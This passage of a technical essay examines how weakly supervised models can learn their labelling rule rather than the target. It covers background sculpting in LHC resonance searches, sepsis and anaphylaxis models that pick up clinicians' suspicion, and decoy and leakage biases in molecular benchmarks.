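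The classifier can then produce a false discovery. For example, a window might contain 100,000 background events and no signal, and the classifier might keep 1% of events in the sidebands but 1.2% in the window. The curve fitted to the sidebands would predict 1,000 selected events in the window, but physicists would count 1,200. That is an excess of 6.3 standard deviations, ignoring the uncertainty in the fit. Physicists call this distortion *background sculpting*.

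It can also hide a real particle. Benkendorfer, Le Pottier and Nachman (2020), in *Simulation-Assisted Decorrelation for Resonant Anomaly Detection*, added a tenth of the dijet mass to each jet's own mass in simulated data. With these altered inputs, CWoLa hunting failed to find 1,500 planted signal events. At strict cut-offs it did worse than random selection, because the signal events resembled events in the sidebands more than those in the window.

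One remedy is to improve the comparison sample. The method in *Classifying Anomalies THrough Outer Density Estimation (CATHODE)* (2021) learns how the inputs vary with mass in the sidebands, then generates artificial background events for masses inside the window. The classifier learns to distinguish these from the real events in the window, so telling the window from the sidebands no longer helps it. The original tests showed no significant sculpting, but they used inputs that were only weakly correlated with mass.

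In *Resonant anomaly detection without background sculpting*, Hallin, Kasieczka and colleagues (2022) showed that stronger correlations can still cause sculpting. They generated events with masses spread evenly from −10 to 10, in arbitrary units. Each event had two inputs, both with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.1 times the mass. They trained a classifier to separate two sets of events from the middle of the mass range. Both sets came from the same distribution, so the classifier could learn only random noise. When they applied it at all masses and kept the highest-scoring events, the flat mass spectrum became severely distorted.

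A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that the classifier favoured high values of one input, and that its cut-off kept the top 1% of events at a mass of 0. At a mass of 10, that input is one standard deviation higher on average, so about 9% of events would pass, compared with only 0.04% at −10. When Hallin and colleagues reduced the correlation a hundredfold, they saw no sculpting.

Sculpting therefore proves only that the score depends on mass, not that the classifier has copied its labelling rule. Hallin and colleagues' solution, LaCATHODE, transforms the inputs so that background events have the same distribution at every mass. In the artificial example, this means subtracting 0.1 times the mass from each input.

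### Tests on background-only data

A real signal would also make the selected spectrum depend on mass, so physicists first test their methods on data that should contain no signal. Amram and colleagues recommend using several sources of such data because each has a weakness. Simulated events may lack quirks of the real detector, and there may be too few of them. A *control region*, a part of the real data where physicists expect almost no signal, may differ from the region they want to search. Physicists can also train a generative model on real events and use it to produce artificial events, but these may be unrealistically easy to imitate for a search method that also uses a generative model.

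The most direct check is to compare the mass spectrum before and after selection. Hallin and colleagues introduced a measure for this, and the version here is equivalent to the one in Benne, Hein and colleagues (2026), *Domain Adaptation against Background Sculpting in Anomaly Detection at the LHC*. Divide the background events into 300 mass bins with N events in each. If the selection keeps a share ε of all events regardless of mass, each bin should keep about εN. If bin i actually keeps kᵢ, then

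χ² = sum over all bins of (kᵢ − εN)² / [ε(1 − ε)N].

Dividing by 299, the number of degrees of freedom, gives a value near 1 when the selection doesn't depend on mass. With a million events and a 1% selection, a value of 10 means the share of events kept in a bin typically differs from the average by about half the average. The same distortion in a tenth as many events would give only about 1.9, so values are comparable only between tests with similar numbers of events. The measure also doesn't account for the order of the bins, so it can't distinguish a gentle slope, which a fitted curve could absorb, from a bump inside the window.

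Physicists can also test whether the classifier can tell the window from the sidebands when every event is background. Its AUROC should then be 0.5. Benkendorfer and colleagues built this check into training by penalising a classifier for separating the two regions in simulated background. This restored nearly all the performance lost when they altered the inputs. They used one simulator in place of real data and a different one for the penalty, so the method did not depend on a perfect simulation.

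Kamenik and Szewc (2022), in *Null Hypothesis Test for Anomaly Detection*, test for any dependence between the score s and the mass m. They use mutual information:

I = sum over all bins of p(s, m) log[p(s, m) / (p(s) p(m))].

Here p(s, m) is the share of events in each combination of score bin and mass bin, while p(s) and p(m) are the shares in each score bin and each mass bin. If score and mass are independent, the true value of I is zero, but random variation makes the estimate slightly positive. In that case, for n events, 2n times the estimate approximately follows a χ² distribution. With 250,000 events and ten bins for each variable, an estimate above about 0.0002 would be significant at the 5% level, so the test can detect a very slight dependence.

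Kamenik and Szewc first applied the test to about 250,000 simulated background events, using ordinary inputs without correcting for their correlation with mass. The test rejected independence with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴, although the data contained no signal. Anyone using it to search for new particles would have mistaken this result for a discovery. They then trained the classifier with the simulation penalty and checked that its AUROC for distinguishing the two regions in simulated background was close to 0.5.

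### What one extra input did

Physicists can also add an input that they know is correlated with mass, retrain the classifier, and see what changes. This is a retraining ablation in reverse. Benne and colleagues did it with the angular distance between the two jets. Ignoring the jets' own masses, the dijet mass m depends on their momenta p₁ and p₂ and the angle θ between them:

m² = 2p₁p₂(1 − cos θ).

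For given momenta, a wider angle means a higher mass, so the angular distance gives the classifier a strong clue about the window.

The data came from the LHC Olympics, a public challenge with simulated collisions. They contained a million background events and a signal from a 3.5 TeV particle. The window ran from 3.3 to 3.7 TeV. The baseline inputs were the mass of the lighter jet, the difference between the two jets' masses, and a measure of whether each jet had two prongs. All of these were only weakly correlated with dijet mass.

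Benne and colleagues compared several ways of supplying the background sample. An idealised detector used true background events from inside the window, which only a simulation can provide. CATHODE generated its own background events, and CWoLa hunting used real sideband events within 0.2 TeV of the window. They trained each method ten times on background alone, set the cut-off to keep 1% of the events in the window, and applied that cut-off at all masses. In separate runs, they added varying amounts of signal to measure sensitivity.

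To reduce sculpting, they used a form of adversarial training called domain adaptation. The first layers of the network turn the inputs into an internal representation, which feeds two further networks. One looks for anomalies. The other tries to predict something about the mass of sideband events, either which side of the window an event came from or the mass itself. During training, the first layers receive the second network's error signal with its sign reversed. In effect, they minimise

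anomaly loss − λ × mass-prediction loss,

so they learn to keep information that helps find anomalies and discard information that reveals the mass. The setting λ controls the balance.

| Method and inputs | Ordinary training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Idealised detector, baseline | Slight sculpting | Sculpting measure close to 1 when predicting the side |
| Idealised detector, angle added | Sculpting measure more than ten times as high | Close to 1 when predicting the side, slightly worse when predicting the mass |
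| CATHODE, angle added | Selected spectrum no longer falls steadily | Smoothly falling spectrum, most sensitivity kept |
| CWoLa hunting, baseline | False bump in the window | Roughly smooth spectrum, sensitivity kept |
| CWoLa hunting, angle added | Severe sculpting and almost no sensitivity | Some sensitivity regained, false bump often still present |

With enough signal, the idealised detector could multiply the significance by about 16, both before and after Benne and colleagues added the angular distance. But in several of the ten runs with the added input, the selected background had a clear bump or dip in the window, which a developer would have missed by checking only how well the detector separated signal from background. This method never compared the window with the sidebands, so the distortion must have come from applying its score at other masses.

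CWoLa hunting also lost its sensitivity, because the classifier could match its labels by recognising the window. Predicting the side of the window did not remove the sculpting at any setting of λ from 0.02 to 5. Predicting the mass removed the false bump in five of ten runs (95% interval 24% to 76%). Benne and colleagues don't know why predicting the mass worked better. One possibility is that the network could keep a rough measure of an event's distance from the centre of the window, which would help to separate the window from the sidebands but reveal little about which side an event came from.

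These results probably overstate how well adversarial training works, because Benne and colleagues chose λ partly by checking how well the classifier found the signal they had planted, which nobody could do for an unknown particle. When λ was too large, some runs failed to detect the signal at all. The researchers also tested only one kind of signal and did not run the sideband fits that would show how many false discoveries remained. For CATHODE, LaCATHODE gave the smoothest spectra but lost somewhat more sensitivity than adversarial training.

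### Two experiments at the LHC

ATLAS and CMS are the two large general-purpose experiments at the LHC. The first ATLAS search to use weak supervision compared the window directly with the sidebands and used only the masses of the two jets as inputs. Adding more inputs would have risked including one correlated with dijet mass.

The ATLAS Collaboration (2025), in *Weakly supervised anomaly detection for resonant new physics*, therefore estimated the background inside the window in two ways. One method trains a classifier to separate real from simulated events in the sidebands, then weights each simulated event in the window by A/(1 − A), where A is the classifier's output, to correct for differences between the simulation and the data. The other transforms real sideband events to resemble events from the window. These estimates allowed the team to add measures of whether a jet had two or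 three prongs.

They also changed how they calculated the labelling variable, dijet mass. The usual formula includes the jets' own masses, which were inputs to the classifier, so they treated each jet as massless. This made the weak label less dependent on the inputs without removing any of them.

Before looking at the final results, the team tested each window on simulated collisions, on a control region with widely separated jets, and on artificial events. These artificial events came from a generative model trained on a small random sample of the real data. Sampling dilutes any signal, because keeping a share q of the events multiplies S/√B by √q. A 1% sample would reduce an excess of three standard deviations to 0.3. In the control region, the team planted a signal that produced a three-standard-deviation excess and confirmed that it disappeared after this procedure.

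A window passed if both the median excess and the spread of results were below one standard deviation in every test. Seven of the eight windows passed, and the team dropped the lowest, where the jets' masses were related differently to dijet mass. Amram and colleagues report that the artificial events revealed this bias more fully than the other tests, which is good evidence for using more than one kind of test.

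The search found no significant excess; the largest was 1.26 standard deviations. But one analysis found a deficit of 2.98 standard deviations in the lowest remaining window. A single test would produce a deficit that large by chance about once in 700 attempts, and the search made 84 overlapping tests, so this could well be a fluctuation. It could also reflect a distortion that was absent from the test samples, which did not show the deficit.

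In its December 2025 study, the CMS team described the five methods it used in its search. For one of them, CWoLa hunting, it trained a separate classifier for each of the two jets and left the jets' momentum out of the inputs. In simulated background, the spectrum after selection was still badly distorted, presumably because other inputs carried some of the same information. The team then weighted the jets in the window so that their momentum distribution matched that of the sidebands. After it retrained the classifiers, the spectrum fell smoothly.

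Another of the five methods, an autoencoder, uses no weak labels. It learns to compress and reconstruct ordinary jets, and jets it reconstructs badly count as anomalies. Its scores were strongly correlated with mass, so the CMS Collaboration used a cut-off that varied with mass and kept the same share of events at every mass. This removed the distortion in the mass spectrum, but the scores still depended on mass. Amram and colleagues note that such a correction is much harder for weakly supervised methods, whose scores change with the data being searched.

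CMS also tested its methods on a known particle, the top quark. Collisions that produce pairs of fast-moving top quarks make up less than 1% of the data, and their jets have an unusual structure. These pairs don't form a bump, so CMS made some changes to the training. The methods then selected samples dominated by these collisions. This confirmed that weak labels can teach a classifier to recognise a real phenomenon in real data, though it did not test the search for a bump.

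### Why physics allows such clean tests

Physicists can simulate millions of events and know which are signal. They can remove the signal, add it back in measured amounts, or strengthen the correlation between one input and the label without changing anything else. They also know the exact labelling rule, which uses a single variable. They can withhold that variable during training and then check the classifier's scores against it.

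Physicists also know what result the background-only test should give. They reserve mass for the final search, so the classifier's score for background events should be independent of it. Any clear dependence is a fault, even if mass would have helped to identify the signal.

Researchers in most other fields have no simulator good enough to supply true labels, and many have no record of the full labelling rule. Even those with both may not know what result to expect. The storm developers could try a similar test on the 530 harmless storms that the rule labelled in the original survey, 70 of them positive and 460 negative. A copy of the rule would separate these two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But reflectivity is evidence of damage, so a good forecaster would also tend to give the 70 positive storms higher scores, and nobody could say in advance how far above 0.5 the AUROC should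 be.

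## Do medical models detect disease or the record of its diagnosis?

Weak labels in medicine often come from hospital records, which depend on what doctors suspected, which tests they ordered and how the hospital billed for the work. The inputs usually come from the same records, so a model can predict the label by detecting that a doctor already suspected the disease.

The usual independent label comes from chart review, in which trained staff read a patient's record and decide whether the patient had the disease. Medical researchers call this the gold standard, but because it is slow and expensive, they often train models on *silver-standard labels*, such as diagnosis codes, mentions of the disease in doctors' notes, or prescriptions for drugs that treat it. The errors in these labels follow the habits of the people who keep the records. *Sepsis in silico* (Al-Sultani, Inglis and colleagues,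 2025) explains that diagnosis codes seldom label patients as having sepsis when they don't, but miss many patients who have it. One reason is that coders can overlook a case if the doctor used a different term for it.

*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (2021) uses the term "clinician-initiated data" for entries that reflect a clinician's decisions, such as test orders, prescriptions and referrals. An order for a blood culture can help predict sepsis before the laboratory has a result, because doctors order the test when they suspect an infection. If that suspicion also led to the diagnosis code, a model could predict the code from the order whether or not the patient had sepsis.

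### Anaphylaxis in two health systems

Anaphylaxis is a severe, rapid allergic reaction. Officials who monitor vaccine and drug safety need to count cases, but in earlier studies only 38% to 72% of patients with a diagnosis code for anaphylaxis really had it. In *Identifying anaphylaxis using weakly-supervised prediction models and natural language processing*, Williamson, Cronkite and colleagues (2026) trained models to find the true cases at Kaiser Permanente Washington and Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Every episode already had a code for anaphylaxis, or a code for a vaguer reaction with other codes to support it. The models therefore had to pick out the true cases from the suspected ones, and the study can't show how they would handle patients whose reactions nobody had coded.

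The team used four silver labels, each a count covering the period from two days before the visit to a week after it:

- visits with an anaphylaxis code
- words in the notes beginning with "anaph"
- notes containing a recognised medical term for anaphylaxis or its treatment
- words beginning with "anaph" or "epine", which also catches the drug epinephrine

They trained a separate model on each label with a method called PheNorm. It uses linear regression to predict the label from the other three labels, counts of about 150 medical concepts in the notes, and facts such as age and treatment. The inputs also include a corrupted copy of the label itself, in which randomly chosen values are replaced with the label's average.

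The damage stops the regression from simply copying the label. Suppose that the label and one other input each have variance 1 and a correlation of ρ, and that the method replaces a share c of the label's values. The best-fitting weights are then

weight on the label = (1 − ρ²) / [1 − (1 − c)ρ²]

weight on the other input = cρ / [1 − (1 − c)ρ²].

With no corruption, the label gets a weight of 1 and the other input gets 0. When c is 0.3, the weights are 0.86 and 0.24 if ρ is 0.6, and 0.44 and 0.62 if ρ is 0.9. Williamson and colleagues report a corruption rate of 0.3, although their formula, read literally, replaces 70% of the values. After training, PheNorm applies the weights to the uncorrupted data and converts the resulting scores into probabilities.

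This limits dependence on any single count but can't correct an error that the counts share. The team did not filter out negated mentions, so a note containing "no sign of anaphylaxis" can raise three of the four labels at once.

For the test, reviewers examined 145 episodes at Kaiser and 254 at Vanderbilt, none of which the team had used in training. They recorded symptoms, timing and exposure to allergens, and a fixed procedure then applied published clinical criteria to these findings, so a doctor's use of the word "anaphylaxis" was not enough to make an episode a true case. But the reviewers still relied on what clinicians had written, so the labels were not fully independent of the records. The table shows each model's AUROC at the site where the team trained it.

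| Silver label | Kaiser | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis codes | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| "Anaph" words | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Medical terms | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| "Anaph" or "epine" words | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Average of the four models | 0.90 | 0.59 |

The difference between the sites seems to come from the test notes rather than the training. Vanderbilt's note-based models scored 0.89 to 0.92 on Kaiser's patients, while the corresponding Kaiser models scored 0.51 to 0.55 on Vanderbilt's. Kaiser's notes came only from outpatient visits and messages, often following up after the reaction. Vanderbilt's covered whole hospital stays, in which anaphylaxis was often a side issue. Williamson and colleagues think the other material obscured the signal. The models may therefore have measured how much the notes discussed anaphylaxis, which tracked the disease well at only one site.

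The study's other accuracy figures can make this failure hard to see. About 70% of Vanderbilt's episodes were true cases, so a model that flagged every episode would have found every true case and been right about 70% of the time. At the cut-offs that gave the best F1 scores, Vanderbilt's models did only slightly better. They found 96% to 100% of true cases, and 71% to 74% of the episodes they flagged were true cases. The main results also omit the natural shortcut-only baseline, which would rank the reviewed episodes by the raw counts alone.

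### Training on the clearest cases

An earlier method, polar labelling, uses only the number of times a patient's record contains a diagnosis code. Wagholikar, Estiri and colleagues (2020), in *Polar labeling*, reasoned that a patient with many asthma codes is more likely to have asthma than a patient with one or two. Among patients with at least one code, they calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of log(count + 1). They labelled a patient positive if

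log(count + 1) ≥ μ + ασ,

where α sets how extreme a case must be. Patients with no codes, or hardly any, were negative, and the method left those in between out of training.

The researchers tested this on six diseases, with a nurse practitioner reviewing 540 charts for each. For five of the six, models trained on 8,000 silver labels matched or outperformed models trained on about 263 of the nurse practitioner's labels. This is good evidence that many silver labels can be more useful for training than a few hundred expert labels. It is weaker evidence that the models learned more than the labelling rule, because their inputs included the number of times each diagnosis appeared in the record.

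The comparison with a simple rule doesn't settle this either. Wagholikar and colleagues used the presence or absence of a code as their baseline. The AUROC of a yes-or-no rule is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Ranking patients by their number of codes would have been a fairer baseline, since a model could beat the yes-or-no rule just by recovering that count.

The results provide little evidence about uncertain patients. The nurse could mark a disease as "possible" or "unknown", and the researchers excluded those charts from the test. These charts made up only 3% of the total, but for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) there were 33 of them, compared with 39 definite cases. The test did include patients with an intermediate number of codes, as the ambiguous-case design requires, but the researchers did not report a separate score for them.

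One result suggests that the clearest cases are not the best ones to learn from. Wagholikar and colleagues varied the cut-off α from −3 to 3, and for most of the diseases the best value was between −0.5 and 0.5. If the log counts follow a bell curve, an α of 0 labels half of the patients with a code as positive, while an α of 2 labels only about 2%. Very strict cut-offs may do worse partly because they leave fewer positive cases to train on. But patients with dozens of codes also differ from those with one or two in how long they have been ill and how often they see a doctor. The researchers warn that their models may therefore miss newly diagnosed patients.

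### A sepsis warning that came after the doctors

Timing matters much more when a model is meant to give a warning. Hundreds of hospitals adopted a sepsis model from Epic, a medical records software company. It is the kind of tool described earlier, with antibiotics among its inputs. Epic's director of nursing told Healthcare IT News that the model used 50 variables, including medication orders (*Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*). The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute reports that Epic had also defined sepsis by the treatment and care that patients received. Clinicians' decisions therefore affected both the model's inputs and its labels.

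Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They used standard definitions of sepsis instead of Epic's. They treated the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians had recognised the problem. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

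| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first relevant order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians acted, the model's alerts were correct about as often as picking patients at random would have been. The AUROC fell furthest, to 0.53, when the team removed only predictions made after a blood culture order. Jenna Wiens, who led the study, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the model's data probably encode clinicians' suspicion of sepsis.

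Earlier predictions have less medical information to draw on, as well as fewer signs of clinicians' suspicion, and both contribute to the fall. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, a loss of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. By that comparison, only about 0.06 of the Epic model's loss suggests dependence on clinicians' actions.

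The scoring method may also have exaggerated the fall. The researchers gave each patient the highest score recorded before the cut-off, and a longer period offers more chances of a high score. If scores were independent random noise, the highest of n scores would beat the highest of k scores with probability

n / (n + k).

If scores were independent random draws from the same distribution, a sepsis patient with 15 scores before the first order would have a higher maximum than a patient with 60 scores only 20% of the time. Real scores for one patient are closely related, so the effect would be much smaller, but it could help explain an AUROC below 0.5. It would also affect the simple model, so the comparison between the two models is more reliable than either figure alone.

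### Does the revised model do better?

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that the company switched to the international definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that, according to company documents, the new version relies less on antibiotic orders and Epic advised hospitals to train it on their own patients.

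*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for predictions made before sepsis onset, and between 0.80 and 0.90 for those made before any order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. At Michigan, it fell only from 0.82 to 0.80. The original model, running in the background on the same patients, did worse at every site, so easier patients can't fully explain the improvement.

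Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, evaluated the new version on 198,494 visits while hiding its scores from clinicians, so its alerts could not influence their orders. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUROC was 0.89, and it did not fall when the team kept only predictions made before culture or antibiotic orders. This provides only limited reassurance, because the study dated the onset of sepsis from the culture or antibiotics and had therefore already excluded most later predictions.

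A lactate order doesn't set the date of onset, and the AUROC before the first such order was only 0.75. Dutta and colleagues nevertheless conclude that restricting the test to the time before clinical recognition caused no significant loss of performance. As the AUROC fell, the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38, so their filter may have changed which patients were compared. The size of the fall is therefore hard to interpret, but it leaves open the possibility that the revised model still benefits from clinicians' suspicion.

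The results also depend on the scoring method. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested a version that had not been adapted to local patients. It found an AUROC of 0.86 using each patient's highest score. It then repeated the test at each hour of the stay, using the highest score from the previous two hours to predict sepsis within the next eight. The average AUROC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Half of the patients without sepsis left within five hours, so they had few chances to record a high score. Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop when they scored individual predictions, to between 0.75 and 0.85 over a 12-hour horizon.

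Even a perfect score on predictions made before treatment would not show that the model detects sepsis that clinicians would miss. Sepsis-3, as these studies applied it, requires a culture and antibiotics, so an untreated patient is labelled as not having sepsis. The circularity test on sepsis labels showed that suspected infection can almost determine the label. Excluding predictions made after treatment starts removes the recorded suspicion from the inputs but leaves it in the labels. A model could still score well by predicting which patients doctors will soon suspect of having an infection.

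### When is a doctor's suspicion legitimate evidence?

A doctor may order a blood culture because a patient looks grey and confused, even if the record mentions neither sign. The order is then evidence of illness, and a model that ignores it will be less accurate. Whether a model should use this evidence depends on what the hospital wants the model to do.

When a model counts past cases of anaphylaxis, there is no reason to exclude what doctors wrote afterwards, because the model only has to distinguish confirmed diagnoses from those that doctors considered and rejected. An early warning, however, has to add to what doctors already know. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and that doctors have ordered cultures for 45 of them and for 95 of the others. A model that gives an alert whenever it finds an order correctly classifies 90% of the patients with sepsis and 90% of those without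 it. But it misses the five patients whom doctors overlooked and who most need an alert.

An order could still be a useful input if the alert goes to someone other than the doctor who placed it, such as a pharmacist or a night team deciding whom to see first. It could also help if the model combines it with later measurements that the doctor hasn't yet read. Developers can test whether the model's other inputs add anything by comparing the full model with a shortcut-only model that uses just the orders. They should also score the full model separately on patients without a relevant order.

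At hospitals that order lactate tests routinely, an order is only weak evidence that a doctor suspects sepsis. At Michigan, 38% of the lactate tests for sepsis patients came from order sets, which are bundles of tests that a doctor requests together. Kamran and colleagues may therefore have excluded some predictions made before anyone suspected sepsis. But the original model's AUROC was still only 0.55 before the first order for antibiotics or fluids, which are more likely to reflect a decision to treat.

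The official time of onset can also come too late to be a useful target. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey of 153 clinicians, who read accounts of eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. The clinicians were reading summaries rather than treating patients on a ward, and the eight cases may not be typical. Still, Dutta and colleagues found that, at a balanced cut-off, the median warning came 3.4 hours before onset, so many such warnings could come after a doctor would have wanted to start treatment.

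Expert panels can label cases without relying on whether the patient was treated. Al-Sultani and colleagues describe a study in which a committee of 18 specialists judged 375 emergency visits using the full medical records. Such a panel could identify an untreated patient with sepsis if the records included enough of the patient's symptoms and test results.

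## Do molecular models learn biology or the way the data were assembled?

The sepsis studies counted untreated patients as not having sepsis. Molecular datasets contain far more of these presumed negatives. Chemists publish the molecules that bind a protein more often than those that don't, and geneticists can often show that a variant causes disease but seldom that one is harmless. Developers therefore choose untested molecules or unclassified variants and presume they are negative. The procedure for choosing them becomes part of the labelling mechanism, and a model can learn to recognise which examples were chosen.

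Some presumed negatives will actually be positive. If a share h of the presumed negatives are positive and look just like the known positives, even a perfect model has an AUROC of only 1 − h/2, because it can't tell the known positives from the hidden ones. Developers can reduce h by choosing negatives that look very different from the known positives, but this also makes the two groups easier to tell apart for reasons unrelated to the target.

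### Molecules presumed not to bind

Many drugs are small molecules that bind to a protein and change how it works. In virtual screening, a program ranks a large library of molecules by how likely each is to bind a given protein, and chemists test the highest-ranked ones. DUD-E, a widely used benchmark for this task, covers 102 proteins. It contains 22,886 *actives*, which laboratory tests have shown to bind, and over a million *decoys*, which its creators presumed not to bind.

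The creators chose decoys with physical properties similar to those of the actives but different structures. To make the decoys unlikely to bind the protein, they ranked the candidates for each active by structural similarity to it and discarded the most similar 75%. But the rule for choosing decoys compares molecules only with other molecules, so a model could learn much of the rule without any information about the protein.

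Chen, Cruz and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset leads to misleading performance*, tested whether this happened. Their neural networks received a three-dimensional grid showing the protein and a molecule that docking software had fitted into it. For each protein, they trained one network on the full grid and a shortcut-only model on a grid in which a single dummy atom replaced the protein. Both kinds had an average AUROC of 0.98 and differed by 0.001 on average. When they removed the protein from the full networks' test data, the AUROC changed by 0.0006 on average and by 0.027 at most.

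The second experiment is strong evidence that these networks didn't use the protein. For one protein examined closely, the scores with and without it had a squared correlation of 0.998, so the individual predictions hardly changed either. But the experiment doesn't show that the networks had learned the decoy rule. Each network's examples all involved the same protein, so it could legitimately have learned from the molecules alone which kinds bind that protein. The docked positions may also have contained some information about the shape of the binding site.

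Tests on new proteins are more informative. Chen and colleagues trained networks on ten proteins and tested them on the other 92. The average AUROC was 0.80 whether or not the networks received the protein as input, although without it they had no information about which protein the molecule was supposed to bind. Some of this success could come from related proteins, which tend to bind similar molecules. To measure how much came from the decoys, the team replaced the decoys in the test data with molecules known to bind other DUD-E proteins. The table shows the average AUROC of networks that were given only the molecule and were each trained on one protein.

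| Protein in the test | Original decoys | Replacement decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Different, with a similar function | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Different, with a different function | 0.62 | 0.50 |

A network that has trained on an unrelated protein and sees only the molecule should do no better than guessing. The networks beat guessing with the original decoys but not with the replacements, which is good evidence that they had learned how the creators chose decoys. In one extreme case, the enzyme COMT, 11 networks each trained on a different unrelated protein all scored above 0.90, and the one trained on an HIV enzyme scored 0.998.

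The 0.93 in the top row probably reflects a resemblance among molecules that bind the same protein. Recognising that resemblance can help chemists find another variation on a known drug, but not a new kind of drug. The replacement decoys are also only presumed not to bind, and Chen and colleagues chose the ones that docking software rated most likely to bind. A few may actually bind, which would make the scores in the right-hand column slightly too low.

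### Do measured labels solve the problem?

LIT-PCBA, a benchmark released in 2020, uses molecules that laboratories tested and found inactive. Huang, Knight and Naprienko (2025), in *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark*, found that memorisation still works on it. Without learning anything or using the protein, their baseline scores each test molecule by its similarity to the closest active molecule in the training data.

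Huang and colleagues measured performance by the enrichment factor, which is the number of actives in the top 1% of the ranking divided by the number expected in a random 1%. The baseline's median across the 15 targets was 4.15, the same as the medians of two recent methods that compare molecules in three dimensions. They also found 2,491 inactive molecules that appeared in both the training and validation data, counting mirror-image and similar forms as the same molecule.

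The identical medians are weak evidence that the three methods perform equally well. For each method, the median came from a target with 24 actives in its test set, and a factor of 4.15 means that the method found exactly one of them. The baseline's mean was 4.35, against 4.66 and 5.21 for the other two. The comparison shows that a method can get a respectable score on LIT-PCBA without any information about proteins. It can't show whether models that receive the protein ignore it, because the other two methods don't use the protein either.

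Other models predict how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. They usually train on PDBbind, a database of measured binding strengths for *complexes*, each a protein with a molecule bound to it. The labels are measurements, but researchers chose which complexes to study. *ToxBench* (2025) cites experiments from 2022 in which the predictions of a model given only the molecule had a correlation of 0.749 with the measured strengths, compared with 0.687 for a model given the interactions between molecule and protein.

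A molecular model can score well because its training and test data overlap. In *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025) found that 49% of the complexes in CASF, the usual test set, had close matches in the PDBbind training data. They then predicted each test complex's binding strength by averaging the binding strengths of the five training complexes with the most similar molecules. This simple lookup's predictions had a correlation of 0.707 with the measurements. The correlation fell to 0.625 after they removed close matches from the training data and reduced repetition within it.

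Graber and colleagues retrained two published models on the filtered data. Pafnucy's performance fell almost to the level of the simple lookups, while GenScore's fell much less. Their own model, GEMS, kept its high score on CASF but failed when they removed the protein. They take this as a sign that GEMS bases its predictions on how the protein and molecule interact. The ablation is good evidence that GEMS doesn't rely on the molecule alone. But GEMS could also depend on the protein because some proteins tend to bind molecules more strongly than others.

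The filter may also exaggerate how much the older models relied on memory. It removes a training complex that resembles a test complex only if their binding strengths are close. The similar complexes that remain are therefore those that would give a wrong prediction if a model copied their binding strengths.

Stricter tests are now common. *HonestAffinity* (2026) uses a different reorganisation of PDBbind as its main test, and reports that the correlations of several published models fell by 0.10 to 0.20 on it. *GRIPHIN* uses both that version and the one by Graber and colleagues. *CausalBind* (Li, Tian and Zhang, 2026) still tests its screening method on DUD-E, along with LIT-PCBA, but adds tests on unfamiliar proteins and molecular structures.

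Li and colleagues also analyse what a model can learn when its training data contain only pairs that bind. If molecules and proteins are independent of each other before this selection, then

P(molecule, protein given binding) ∝ P(molecule) × P(protein) × P(binding given both).

Suppose that oily molecules bind oily sites, and watery molecules bind watery sites, 3% of the time, while mismatched pairs bind 1% of the time. If all four combinations are tested equally often, matched pairs make up 75% of those that bind. A model can learn the preference from that imbalance without seeing any pairs that don't bind. But chemists often design molecules for a particular protein, so the type of molecule tested depends on the type of site. If chemists mostly tried oily molecules on oily sites, matched pairs would dominate the data even if they bound no more often than mismatched ones.

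### Labels that draw on earlier predictors

A missense variant changes one amino acid in a protein. Some cause disease and many are harmless. Laboratories submit their judgements to ClinVar, a public database, but *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* reports that about 90% of the missense variants there are still of uncertain significance. Developers train and test predictors mostly on the rest.

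Laboratories classify a variant by combining evidence such as patients' symptoms, how the variant runs in families, and the scores of existing predictors. *Ancestry-specific performance of variant effect predictors in clinical variant classification* describes a scheme in which a score from REVEL, MutPred2 or AlphaMissense can contribute up to four points for or against a variant being harmful. Testing a new predictor on the resulting labels therefore partly measures its agreement with the old ones.

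The labels also depend on allele frequency, or how common a variant is. A variant with a frequency above 5% in a reference population counts as benign on that evidence alone, as Livesey and Marsh (2025) explain in *Variant effect predictor correlation with functional assays*. Many predictors also take allele frequency as an input, so they can recover this part of the labelling rule, much as a network given bilirubin could recover the liver score.

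*Beyond the Black Box* reports a retraining ablation for ACVRL1, a gene whose harmful variants cause a blood vessel disorder. A model that used REVEL and allele frequency had an AUROC of 0.995 on the best-supported labels, compared with 0.930 for a model without them. Only nine of the 117 variants were benign, so each accounts for a ninth of the AUROC, and a large error on one could explain the whole gap. The removed inputs may also have carried real information. Since the test labels can draw on the same two sources, the test can't show which model better identifies harmful variants.

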